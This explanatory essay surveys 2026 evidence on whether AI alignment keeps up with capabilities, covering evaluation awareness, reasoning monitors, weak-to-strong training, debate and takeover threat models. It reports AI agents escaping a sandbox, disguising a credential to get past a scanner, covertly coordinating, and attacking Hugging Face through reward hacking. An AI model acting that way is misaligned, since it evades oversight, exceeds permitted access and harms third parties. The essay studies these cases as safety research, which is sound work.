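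It is difficult to remove a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. In one small training run, researchers filtered out every example that mentioned evaluation, but the model still came to mention it more often. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might make awareness "less visible rather than less salient".

Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, because they can recognise one without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Anthropic's went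 from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. These models were asked to make the distinction, and models may not often consider it unprompted. In OpenAI's samples of real use, reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra attacking targets outside its instructions in simulated security tasks. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. It often considered whether the setting was a simulation, but the institute could not yet say how much that affected its behavior. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is less dangerous than one that would also attack real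 targets, but both could get the same score. Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model is less aligned than its score.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Developers have had an advantage over most judges because reasoning models write out their thoughts before acting. Monitoring that text has helped OpenAI find and reduce misbehaviour. Gizmodo notes that researchers from the company co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

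In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitors were substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of earlier models. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra could also do more without writing out its reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Much of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length. Monitors that saw only its actions did better than with its predecessor, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

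By OpenAI's other measures, Astra was the better-aligned model. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had made METR's estimates uncertain. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor relied on the models' reasoning, so a model whose reasoning was harder to read could get fewer flags without behaving any better. But to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's severe misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for coding tasks, where OpenAI found that many of the most destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the replays against 2.8% for Sol, but Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags in the tasks where neither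 model showed this awareness. The improvement is probably real, at least for everyday programming.

Apollo Research was more cautious about deliberate deception. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 (36%) for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra said it was being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

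OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The company also said it would not accept further loss of monitoring past a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

### Strong students with weak teachers

One way to strengthen measurement is to rely less on the judge. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from the labels, and researchers check whether the student does better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for a person teaching a more capable system. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

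gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses a classifier to predict whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If the classifier predicts that it can, the method trains the student on its own answer. Otherwise, the method adjusts the teacher's label by comparing it with the labels of similar questions, then trains the student on the adjusted label. The student had 14 billion parameters, and the teachers were GPT-2 and a newer model with 1.8 billion. The table gives the share of the gap that each method recovered on three sets of questions.

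| Teacher and method | Science | Reading, yes or no | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2, selective training | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Newer teacher, plain training | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Newer teacher, selective training | 71% | 41% | 45% |

On the science questions, the student taught by GPT-2 reached 83.3% accuracy, well above its teacher's 64.7% but below its ceiling of 93.4%. On the yes-or-no questions, the student reached only 68.6%, against a ceiling of 89.9%, and three of the rival methods that Lang and colleagues tried left it less accurate than the teacher.

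These gains are real but hard to extend to alignment beyond human level. The questions had two possible answers, and the student had probably learned most of what it needed before it was trained on the task. The classifier also learned from other questions with known answers. Developers would have few such questions about the behaviour that matters most, such as how a model acts when it predicts that it won't be caught. Human raters may also make consistent mistakes that a strong student learns to predict and copy, which is a harder problem than GPT-2's confused answers.

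### Help for a weak judge

Scalable oversight keeps the judge but gives it help. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments that compared debate with a single adviser whom the researchers told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Both human and AI judges were less accurate with the single adviser. In the human experiments, many errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had reason to point out.

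Debate becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the judge and the model widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for flaws planted in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which weak models could judge strong ones under some conditions, but not when the gap was too large.

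The best way to help a judge depends on how capable the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of debating. It beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, perhaps because they found an agreed answer easier to check than two clever arguments. For stronger judges it did worse than debate, by 3.7% and 2.8%. A method that a company tunes with capable judges may therefore be the wrong one once its models outperform those judges.

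Replacing human judges with AI ones also has a drawback, which is the main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The contrast is tentative because, in the tests with commercial models, the debaters were not much more capable than the judges. The debaters were also assigned the statements they argued for. A model free to choose its own falsehood could pick the one its judge was least able to detect, so these average results may be a poor guide to the worst case.

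Greenblatt told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into it than he'd hoped. He also thinks that many methods start to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". The experiments fit both remarks, since help lets a judge manage a larger gap, but no method worked equally well at every gap.

### Looking inside the model

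Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could provide a second measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models for signs that they recognized tests. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In one prompt of each pair, the model was told it was talking to a real user, and in the other, to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts to get a direction. They could then use this direction as a detector, called a probe, by scoring any new prompt on how far the model's activity lay along it.

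At its best layer, each model's probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, on the same scale as *EvalDetectBench*, but at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no awareness of a test. The probe also failed to identify the prompts on which a model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of three of the models towards the test side, those models wrote about being tested more often. The probe had evidently found something connected with awareness that reading the answers would miss.

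The probe is still a crude measure. A score of 0.7 means that it ranks a test prompt and a real prompt in the wrong order up to 30% of the time. The comparison also used real users' chats and questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect what benchmark questions look like.

Even a crude second measure can be valuable if it misses different faults from the first. In the example of 100 faults, an independent check that finds half of whatever remains would find 14 faults in one model and 38 in the other, although both had perfect scores. But if the developer then trains on those results, the model may learn to hide its faults from the second check too. OpenAI similarly warns that training a model against its written reasoning or against probes may make it better at avoiding detection. It is safest to keep the second measure out of training,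 much as Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents. Even then, retraining until a model passes can select for one whose faults the check misses. If a badly aligned model passes the check 10% of the time, the developer has a better than even chance of approving a bad model within seven tries.

### Is judging easier than doing?

People who hold the momentum view can reply that judges don't need to match the model, because judging is often easier than doing. A proof cited in *The Oversight Game* supports this. It shows that if two debaters argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. In practice, debaters argue imperfectly and judges make mistakes. The reply is stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

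People can best check the work of a model that outperforms them when that work is a mathematical proof. If a model writes the proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, however hard the proof was to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant, but the statement is usually only a few lines long, even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages. A proof in ordinary prose is harder to judge, because a referee needs to know the field well enough to notice a missing step.

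Tests can check what a large codebase does in the situations somebody thought of, but Wentworth argues that it matters more than just whether code works, and that people who know little about software can't tell good engineers from bad. Skilled judges do much better. In METR's review, maintainers rejected contributions that had passed the tests, but each contribution was short enough to read. Suppose a model delivers 1,000 files and a reviewer reads 20 at random. The reviewer has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example of a bad habit found in 20% of the files, but only a 2% chance of opening the one file that contains a deliberate flaw. Sampling therefore easily catches common faults such as sycophancy, but it can miss sabotage, which may appear only once.

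The reply is weak for a research plan, because there is nothing to run and a bad plan may take months to fail. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the papers' original authors could confidently reject the agents' results, but they had already done the research themselves. No judge has that advantage on a question nobody has answered, which would matter greatly if AI systems took over alignment research. A reviewer can pick out the claims in a plan that a small experiment would settle, but must still decide whether the plan is worth pursuing. A more capable planner would be most useful, and hardest to check, on that decision.

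Some questions about alignment are as easy to judge as a formal proof because the developer sets up the situation and knows the right answer in advance. If OpenAI switches off a model's search tool, it knows that an honest report has to mention the failure, however capable the model is. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left out the failure ten times as often as Astra. Tests like this could remain useful well past human level as long as models don't recognise them. But they cover only situations that a developer can stage convincingly. Nobody can safely give a model a real chance to escape human control to see whether it declines, and newer models are getting better at recognising staged chances.

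## Do fixes made on one generation of models hold for the next?

When developers build a new model, they reuse most of the tests, data and training methods that worked on the previous one, and they increasingly use the previous model to help train and check its successor. If the fixes hold every time, nobody has to judge a model far above their own level, because a slightly weaker model that is already trusted can check each new one. Some fixes carried over in 2026, but OpenAI twice ran into serious misbehaviour that it had not anticipated.

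### One small step at a time

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* sets out this hope, the core of the momentum view, in detail. On this view, each generation of AI only has to manage "aligning a slightly more capable successor", so alignment need not get much harder as capabilities rise. The essay credits most of its case to earlier writing by Christiano, Carlsmith and others. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

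The essay's main example starts with agents that do machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. It assumes that developers can still check whether these agents follow instructions. The developers ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system then builds another that people can trust outside machine learning, for instance in diplomacy, and so on. The chain works only if building a trustworthy 24-month agent is a 12-month task.

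The weaker agents also need a way to check the stronger one. Many of them could share the scoring. They could also collect forecasting questions about events that have already happened. They would know the outcomes and the agent in training would not, so they could grade forecasts they could never have made themselves. This second method works only for questions with known answers. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year.

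The essay argues that the labour for oversight grows along with the models' abilities, since each generation can both do work and check it. This is its answer to the worry that splitting one enormous jump into many small ones only hides the jump. In Carlsmith's terms, each generation would raise the safety range before the next raised the capability frontier.

The first model doesn't have to be perfectly aligned either. The essay describes a "basin of instruction following", in which a model that follows instructions on some tasks helps to build one that follows them on more. As evidence, it cites models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, that also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. This is encouraging evidence about new subjects, but much weaker evidence about situations in which a model could gain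 something by disobeying.

Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and still be all right, and he compares the process to engineers learning from a bridge that fell. He also expects developers to set a model's values early in training, while it is still less capable than the model overseeing it, and then preserve them as it improves.

The essay is fairly cautious. It concedes that agents could already be misaligned by the time they can do year-long research, and it describes the book's arguments as compatible with any probability of AI takeover between 10% and 90%.

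### How smooth is progress?

Steps between generations of models can be small only if AI progress is gradual. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021 whether it would be. Christiano expected slightly worse versions of any transformative AI to come first and have large effects, because so many people would be trying to profit from them. Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps were more likely. He cited human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to technology far beyond that of any other animal.

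Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term prediction on which they clearly disagreed. One they found was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was therefore better, but the result shows only that progress was fast, and fast progress can still be smooth. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in roughly straight lines, which looks more like the smooth progress Christiano expected.

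Models' capabilities can change suddenly even when their average success rate rises smoothly, so a developer who tracks only the average could miss most of the change. In the AI Security Institute's 32-step cyberattack, for example, raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 98% would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from 19% to 52%, if the steps are independent.

### What short tasks can't show

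Some behaviour can't appear until tasks are long enough, even if abilities rise smoothly. A model that answers single questions can't spend a budget on something its owner never approved, forget an instruction it received three days ago, or announce one plan and carry out another. A perfect record on short tasks doesn't show whether a model will do these things on longer ones, but a developer may mistake that record for success.

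Longer tasks can expose faults that short tests miss, even if the model's tendencies stay the same. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden once in every 10,000 actions. A test of 20 actions would have about a 0.2% chance of including an attempt, while a project of 10,000 actions would have a 63% chance. The developer could find this fault by running thousands of short tests. But if the model misbehaves only after days of failure, or only once it has found a way around some barrier, short tests won't reveal the fault however many are run, because they end before that point.

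Someone who holds the momentum view can reply that honesty on short and long tasks probably comes from the same learned trait. Developers can also lengthen tasks in small steps, such as from two hours to four, and should notice problems while they are still minor if they check at every length.

### Why Hubinger thinks the hard part is ahead

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted in November 2025 from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each reach after ideal reflection, he would probably pick Claude's.

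He is still worried because the problems that developers have solved were easy to see. He uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment could be as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo moon landings. Training away detectable misbehaviour is at the steam-engine end. Developers would probably succeed at it even if alignment as a whole were as hard as Apollo, so their success is only weak evidence of how hard the rest will be.

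Hubinger's first example is the misaligned persona, a bad character that a model takes on. So far such personas have mostly been easy to detect because they wrote their intentions in their reasoning, and some behaved like villains from fiction about AI. He expects later personas to hide better, because training rewards personas that perform well and a more capable model can play a more capable character. Correcting many easily detected personas may therefore teach a developer little about correcting one that hides well.

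Training on long tasks worries him most. A model that learns to run a business earns more reward by gathering resources and influence, and doing this well for months requires an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. If those goals differed from the developer's, the agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed them. Training would then have no bad behaviour to correct.

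At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20% to 25%, compared with 10% to 15% for misaligned personas and 5% to 10% for misalignment arising from pretraining alone. He has since lowered the last figure to between 1% and 5%, because larger models did not develop the problem. He therefore treats experience with successive generations as evidence, at least about dangers those generations could have shown. But he thought developers had hardly begun the long-task training he fears.

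He also doubts that the steps between models will stay small, since exponential progress makes each gap wider than the last. That depends on the unit of measurement. METR's time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so each step adds more hours than the one before, while the gain on Epoch's index has been steady. Neither unit measures the gap that has to stay small, which is how hard it is for one model to check the next.

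### A different way of learning

A run of successes could also end because developers change how models learn. Steven Byrnes (2025) examines this possibility in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Soares used "sharp left turn" in 2022 for a point at which an AI system's abilities extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. Byrnes applies the term to the change from models that improve only when people train them to models that keep learning on their own.

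Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data, because they think of ideas, reject those that don't make sense, and build on the rest. Byrnes thought the public models of the time could produce ideas but could hardly do the whole cycle, because what a model worked out in one session did not carry over to the next. He also does not mean AI systems that do AI research the way people do now. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

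Yudkowsky, quoted by Byrnes, argues that alignment might not keep up with capabilities because experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken values. Wrong predictions fail in any field, so a good method of finding things out works even in fields where the model wasn't trained. But if a model's values match its developer's only in familiar situations, nothing similar corrects them in new ones. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

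Byrnes imagines a designer who wants early humans to leave many descendants, so she gives them drives such as hunger and curiosity. Her design works well in Africa 100,000 years ago. When she returns today, she finds people playing video games and using birth control. The drives are the same, but people have invented options she never tested.

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue the opposite. Knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it, and someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. A model that learned such preferences from people could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes accepts that this would work for a model with a robust motivation to obey, but he is not confident that the motivation would survive repeated rounds of new ideas, and he leans towards pessimism.

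If Byrnes is right, fixes made on today's models are evidence about a kind of system that developers will eventually replace. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, possibly a couple of years. That would give developers time to study models that learn a little on their own before they build ones that learn a lot, but he expects them to waste it.

### The first model that could take over

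Yudkowsky and Soares make another argument that applies even if progress is smooth and learning methods stay the same. Developers can learn from a failure only if they are still in control afterwards. Sooner or later they will build a model that could seize control if it tried, and they have to get that one right on the first attempt. All their earlier experience will come from models that could not have seized control.

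*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* restates the problem using an AI system that could replace people with puppets that keep praising it. No training task offers that choice, so no reward can have taught the system to refuse it. The essay replies that the situation would not be completely new, because to take over, the system would have to disobey instructions in the middle of a research task much like the ones in its training, where it had learned to follow them.

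That reply is reasonable for habits, but it doesn't apply to a model that follows instructions only because disobeying has never yet benefited it. Such a model would look the same in every earlier test as one that follows instructions out of habit.

Garriga-Alonso answers that no new model will be far enough ahead of everything else to take over by itself. Hubinger agrees that a model that far ahead is unlikely, but he thinks a misaligned model might not need that much power. If it helps build its successor, it could align the successor to itself instead of to people, and leave any takeover to a later generation. The critical attempt would then come much earlier, with the first misaligned model that can sabotage alignment research without getting caught. Close supervision can postpone that point, as in Barnes's idea of a buffer, but it has to work on a model that is helping to design the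 supervision.

### The arithmetic of inheritance

Each time one generation helps to build the next, alignment either carries over or fails to. If it carries over with probability p and the handovers are independent, the chance that n in a row succeed is

P(all succeed) = p^n

| Reliability of each handover | Chance that ten in a row succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

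If a method has a 95% chance of working on each generation of models, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance of working on ten generations in a row.

Correction between steps improves the odds a great deal. Suppose that checks catch a share c of the failed handovers and that the developer repairs every failure they catch before building another model. Then

P(all succeed) = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c))^n

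If p is 95% and the checks catch 80% of failures, the chance of an uncorrected failure falls from 5% to 1% per generation. The chance of getting through all ten generations without one then rises from about 60% to 90%. This is a strong argument for the momentum view, since neither the training nor the checks have to be excellent.

As with judges, adding more checks helps most if they miss different things. Three checks that each catch 80% of failures together miss only 0.8% if their errors are unrelated, which raises the chance of ten successes to 99.6%. If all three miss the same failures, the chance stays at 90%. For example, checks that all depend on a model's written reasoning would probably miss the same hidden faults.

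A blind spot that lasts for many generations can be worse than independent failures, depending on when it takes effect. Suppose a training method has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that ruins the first handover, and works every time if it doesn't. The chance of ten successes is then 95%, compared with 60% if each handover had a separate 5% chance of failing, and the developer discovers any flaw immediately. A flaw that has no effect until models are capable enough to hide their misconduct is far more dangerous, because earlier handovers succeed whether or not it exists. If there is a 20% chance of such a flaw and nobody can detect it in time, the chance of success can't exceed 80%, however reliable everything else is.

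A good record cannot rule this out. Even if every handover carried the same risk, ten successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that each handover is at least 74% reliable. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row, and no developer will build that many generations. Other evidence is needed. Hubinger's essay recommends building deliberately misaligned models, which researchers call model organisms, and testing whether a training method can correct them. Because the researchers introduced the fault themselves, they know what a successful repair looks like.

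Smaller steps do not automatically help either. If halving the size of each step also halves its risk of failure, from 5% to 2.5%, 20 small steps have about the same 60% chance of all succeeding as ten large ones. If halving the size instead cuts the risk to a quarter of the original, 1.25%, the chance rises to 78%. The momentum view therefore depends on risk falling faster than step size.

These calculations treat each handover as a success or a failure, but the idea of a basin is about degrees. Let d stand for how far a generation's behaviour is from what developers want, k for the share of that deviation which passes to the next generation, and e for the new deviation that each handover adds:

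d(next) = k × d + e

Suppose the first model starts with no deviation, and each later generation multiplies the deviation it inherits by k and adds a new deviation e. If each generation corrects half of what it inherits (k = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2e. If each passes on all of it (k = 1), the total after ten handovers is 10e. If misaligned models make their successors worse (k = 1.2), it reaches about 26e. People who believe in the basin expect k to be below one. Hubinger worries that sabotage could push k above one, perhaps only after several generations in which it looked safely low.

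### OpenAI's long-running model

Events in 2026 partly tested these arguments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

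Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post the results only on Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to post them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries.

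On another problem, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and openly wrote that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so safeguards that approved one action at a time did not detect what the steps were leading to. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which only long tests reveal.

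OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

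This closely matches what the momentum view predicts. The failures were new but survivable, and OpenAI learned enough from them to make repairs. It is less clear how much the model itself improved, because the repairs combined further training with closer supervision. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

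### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that account, OpenAI linked unusual activity on its own systems to the recent break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say that the research model that led the break-in was the long-running one, so the attack is not evidence that those repairs failed.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found for METR during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents isolated, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

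The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into programs by using one specified flaw in each. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and a shared message board let them make discoveries that none would have made alone. They worked out the correct answers within hours, but believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had found those answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

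OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver. Either way, the motive looks like reward hacking, a familiar fault that had never before led hundreds of agents to attack another company. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

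The message board also gave the agents a crude form of the accumulation that Byrnes describes. Discoveries outlasted the agents that made them, later agents built on them, and some agents drifted from their own tasks to working for the group. This was not a sharp left turn, because the underlying models learned nothing permanent, but it was a small example of agents creating options for themselves that their developer had not tested.

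An earlier repair shows how a fix can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that agents began leaving one another messages during training in May. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. They closed the known security hole and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the board. By 8 July, agents had built another one by a different method. They were still inclined to look for a way to communicate after OpenAI had removed the first.

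Training had probably strengthened that inclination. OpenAI's later review found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication also increased, which OpenAI believes spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Its staff found these trends only after the attack, using monitors they had improved with what they knew by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

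The attack was also hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The AI readers made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reading transcripts, and he mentioned length as a minor complication. Eight months later, the length of the transcripts alone had forced three experienced researchers to rely on a model they could not fully trust.

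### What each side can claim from 2026

Supporters of the momentum view can fairly claim that both failures at OpenAI were survivable and led to specific repairs. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI was able to stop the evaluations, lock away the research model and withstand the pauses that followed. The attack began with agents stuck on broken tests, which developers can address. GPT-6 Astra also had a lower rate of severe misbehaviour than Sol on coding tasks, which suggests that at least some alignment gains reached the next generation.

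People who expect fixes to stop carrying over to new models can point out that developers worked for years to reduce reward hacking, yet it returned in a more elaborate form in more capable and persistent models. They can also cite OpenAI's own statement that long tasks revealed new behaviour. Neither incident tests the first-attempt argument, since these models could not have seized control, and none of the evidence shows what happens when models keep learning on their own. A longer run of survivable failures would not settle those questions either.

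Anthropic's published risk ratings are harder to use as evidence. The company rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from its successor, Opus 5.5, as "low". The increase doesn't show that a fix failed, because risk can rise with capability even if behaviour is no worse. For the same reason, a developer can't simply carry over its safety case from one model to the next.

The record is least reassuring about how quickly a developer notices a failure. OpenAI discovered the attack through an alert on 19 July, about ten weeks after the first message in May. A correction helps only if it comes before the faulty model is used to build the next one. Ten weeks may be soon enough while people take many months to build each generation, but it would be too late if agents were already using the faulty model to train its successor.

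## Can AI researchers keep alignment work moving?

Automated alignment research is alignment research done largely by AI systems. If models can do research, developers can use them for alignment as well as capabilities, so whatever speeds up one also speeds up the other. By late 2026, this had worked well for faults that a benchmark could measure. It was much less clear whether it could work for judging whether a new model is safe.

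### The plan and its first version

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have stated safety plans that involve relying on their models for more of the safety work as the models improve. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, thought this sounded circular, "almost satirical". Cotra replied that people often use a technology against the problems it creates. Cars, for example, helped the police as well as criminals.

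Leike proposed an early version in 2022, and in July 2023 OpenAI made it a programme called Superalignment, which he led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Leike said the goal was to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, which would help align a better version of itself, and so on until a later version could solve the full problem.

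Leike expected to hand tasks over to AI one type at a time, such as running experiments or suggesting follow-ups to a finished paper. He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, because the tasks left for people limit the overall speed-up.

The programme ended too early to test this. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where researchers have since tried the idea on a smaller scale.

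### How Anthropic's automated researchers work

Anthropic first tried using AI agents for alignment research on weak-to-strong training, for which people had already defined a score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agents only had to optimise against that score. The agents outperformed human researchers, although they could also run many more experiments.

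In the larger study, from August 2026, agents hill-climbed on ten alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of that study, describes the search in detail. For each failure, four AI "librarians" first survey the published methods for fixing it. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

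In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method, and writes a short paper explaining it. It has to write the paper before training, so it can't invent a justification once it knows the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers. The agent then trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores the trained model, and the other agents can see the result and build on the code.

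The first version of the study, also by Chen and colleagues, gives the share of the possible improvement that the best method achieved on each failure. The researchers also tried the method on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share achieved | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
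| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
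| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The methods also improved the larger models on the hidden benchmark. However, the researchers had to repeat the training on each larger model, so only the training methods carried over, not the improvements themselves. Even the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters.

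Chen and colleagues also ran Petri, an automated audit that uses newly invented situations. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The audit is better evidence than the hidden benchmark, because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit.

After the repairs, the models were worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the study's check could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, while the revised version says they "largely" did.

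### A weaker model training a stronger one

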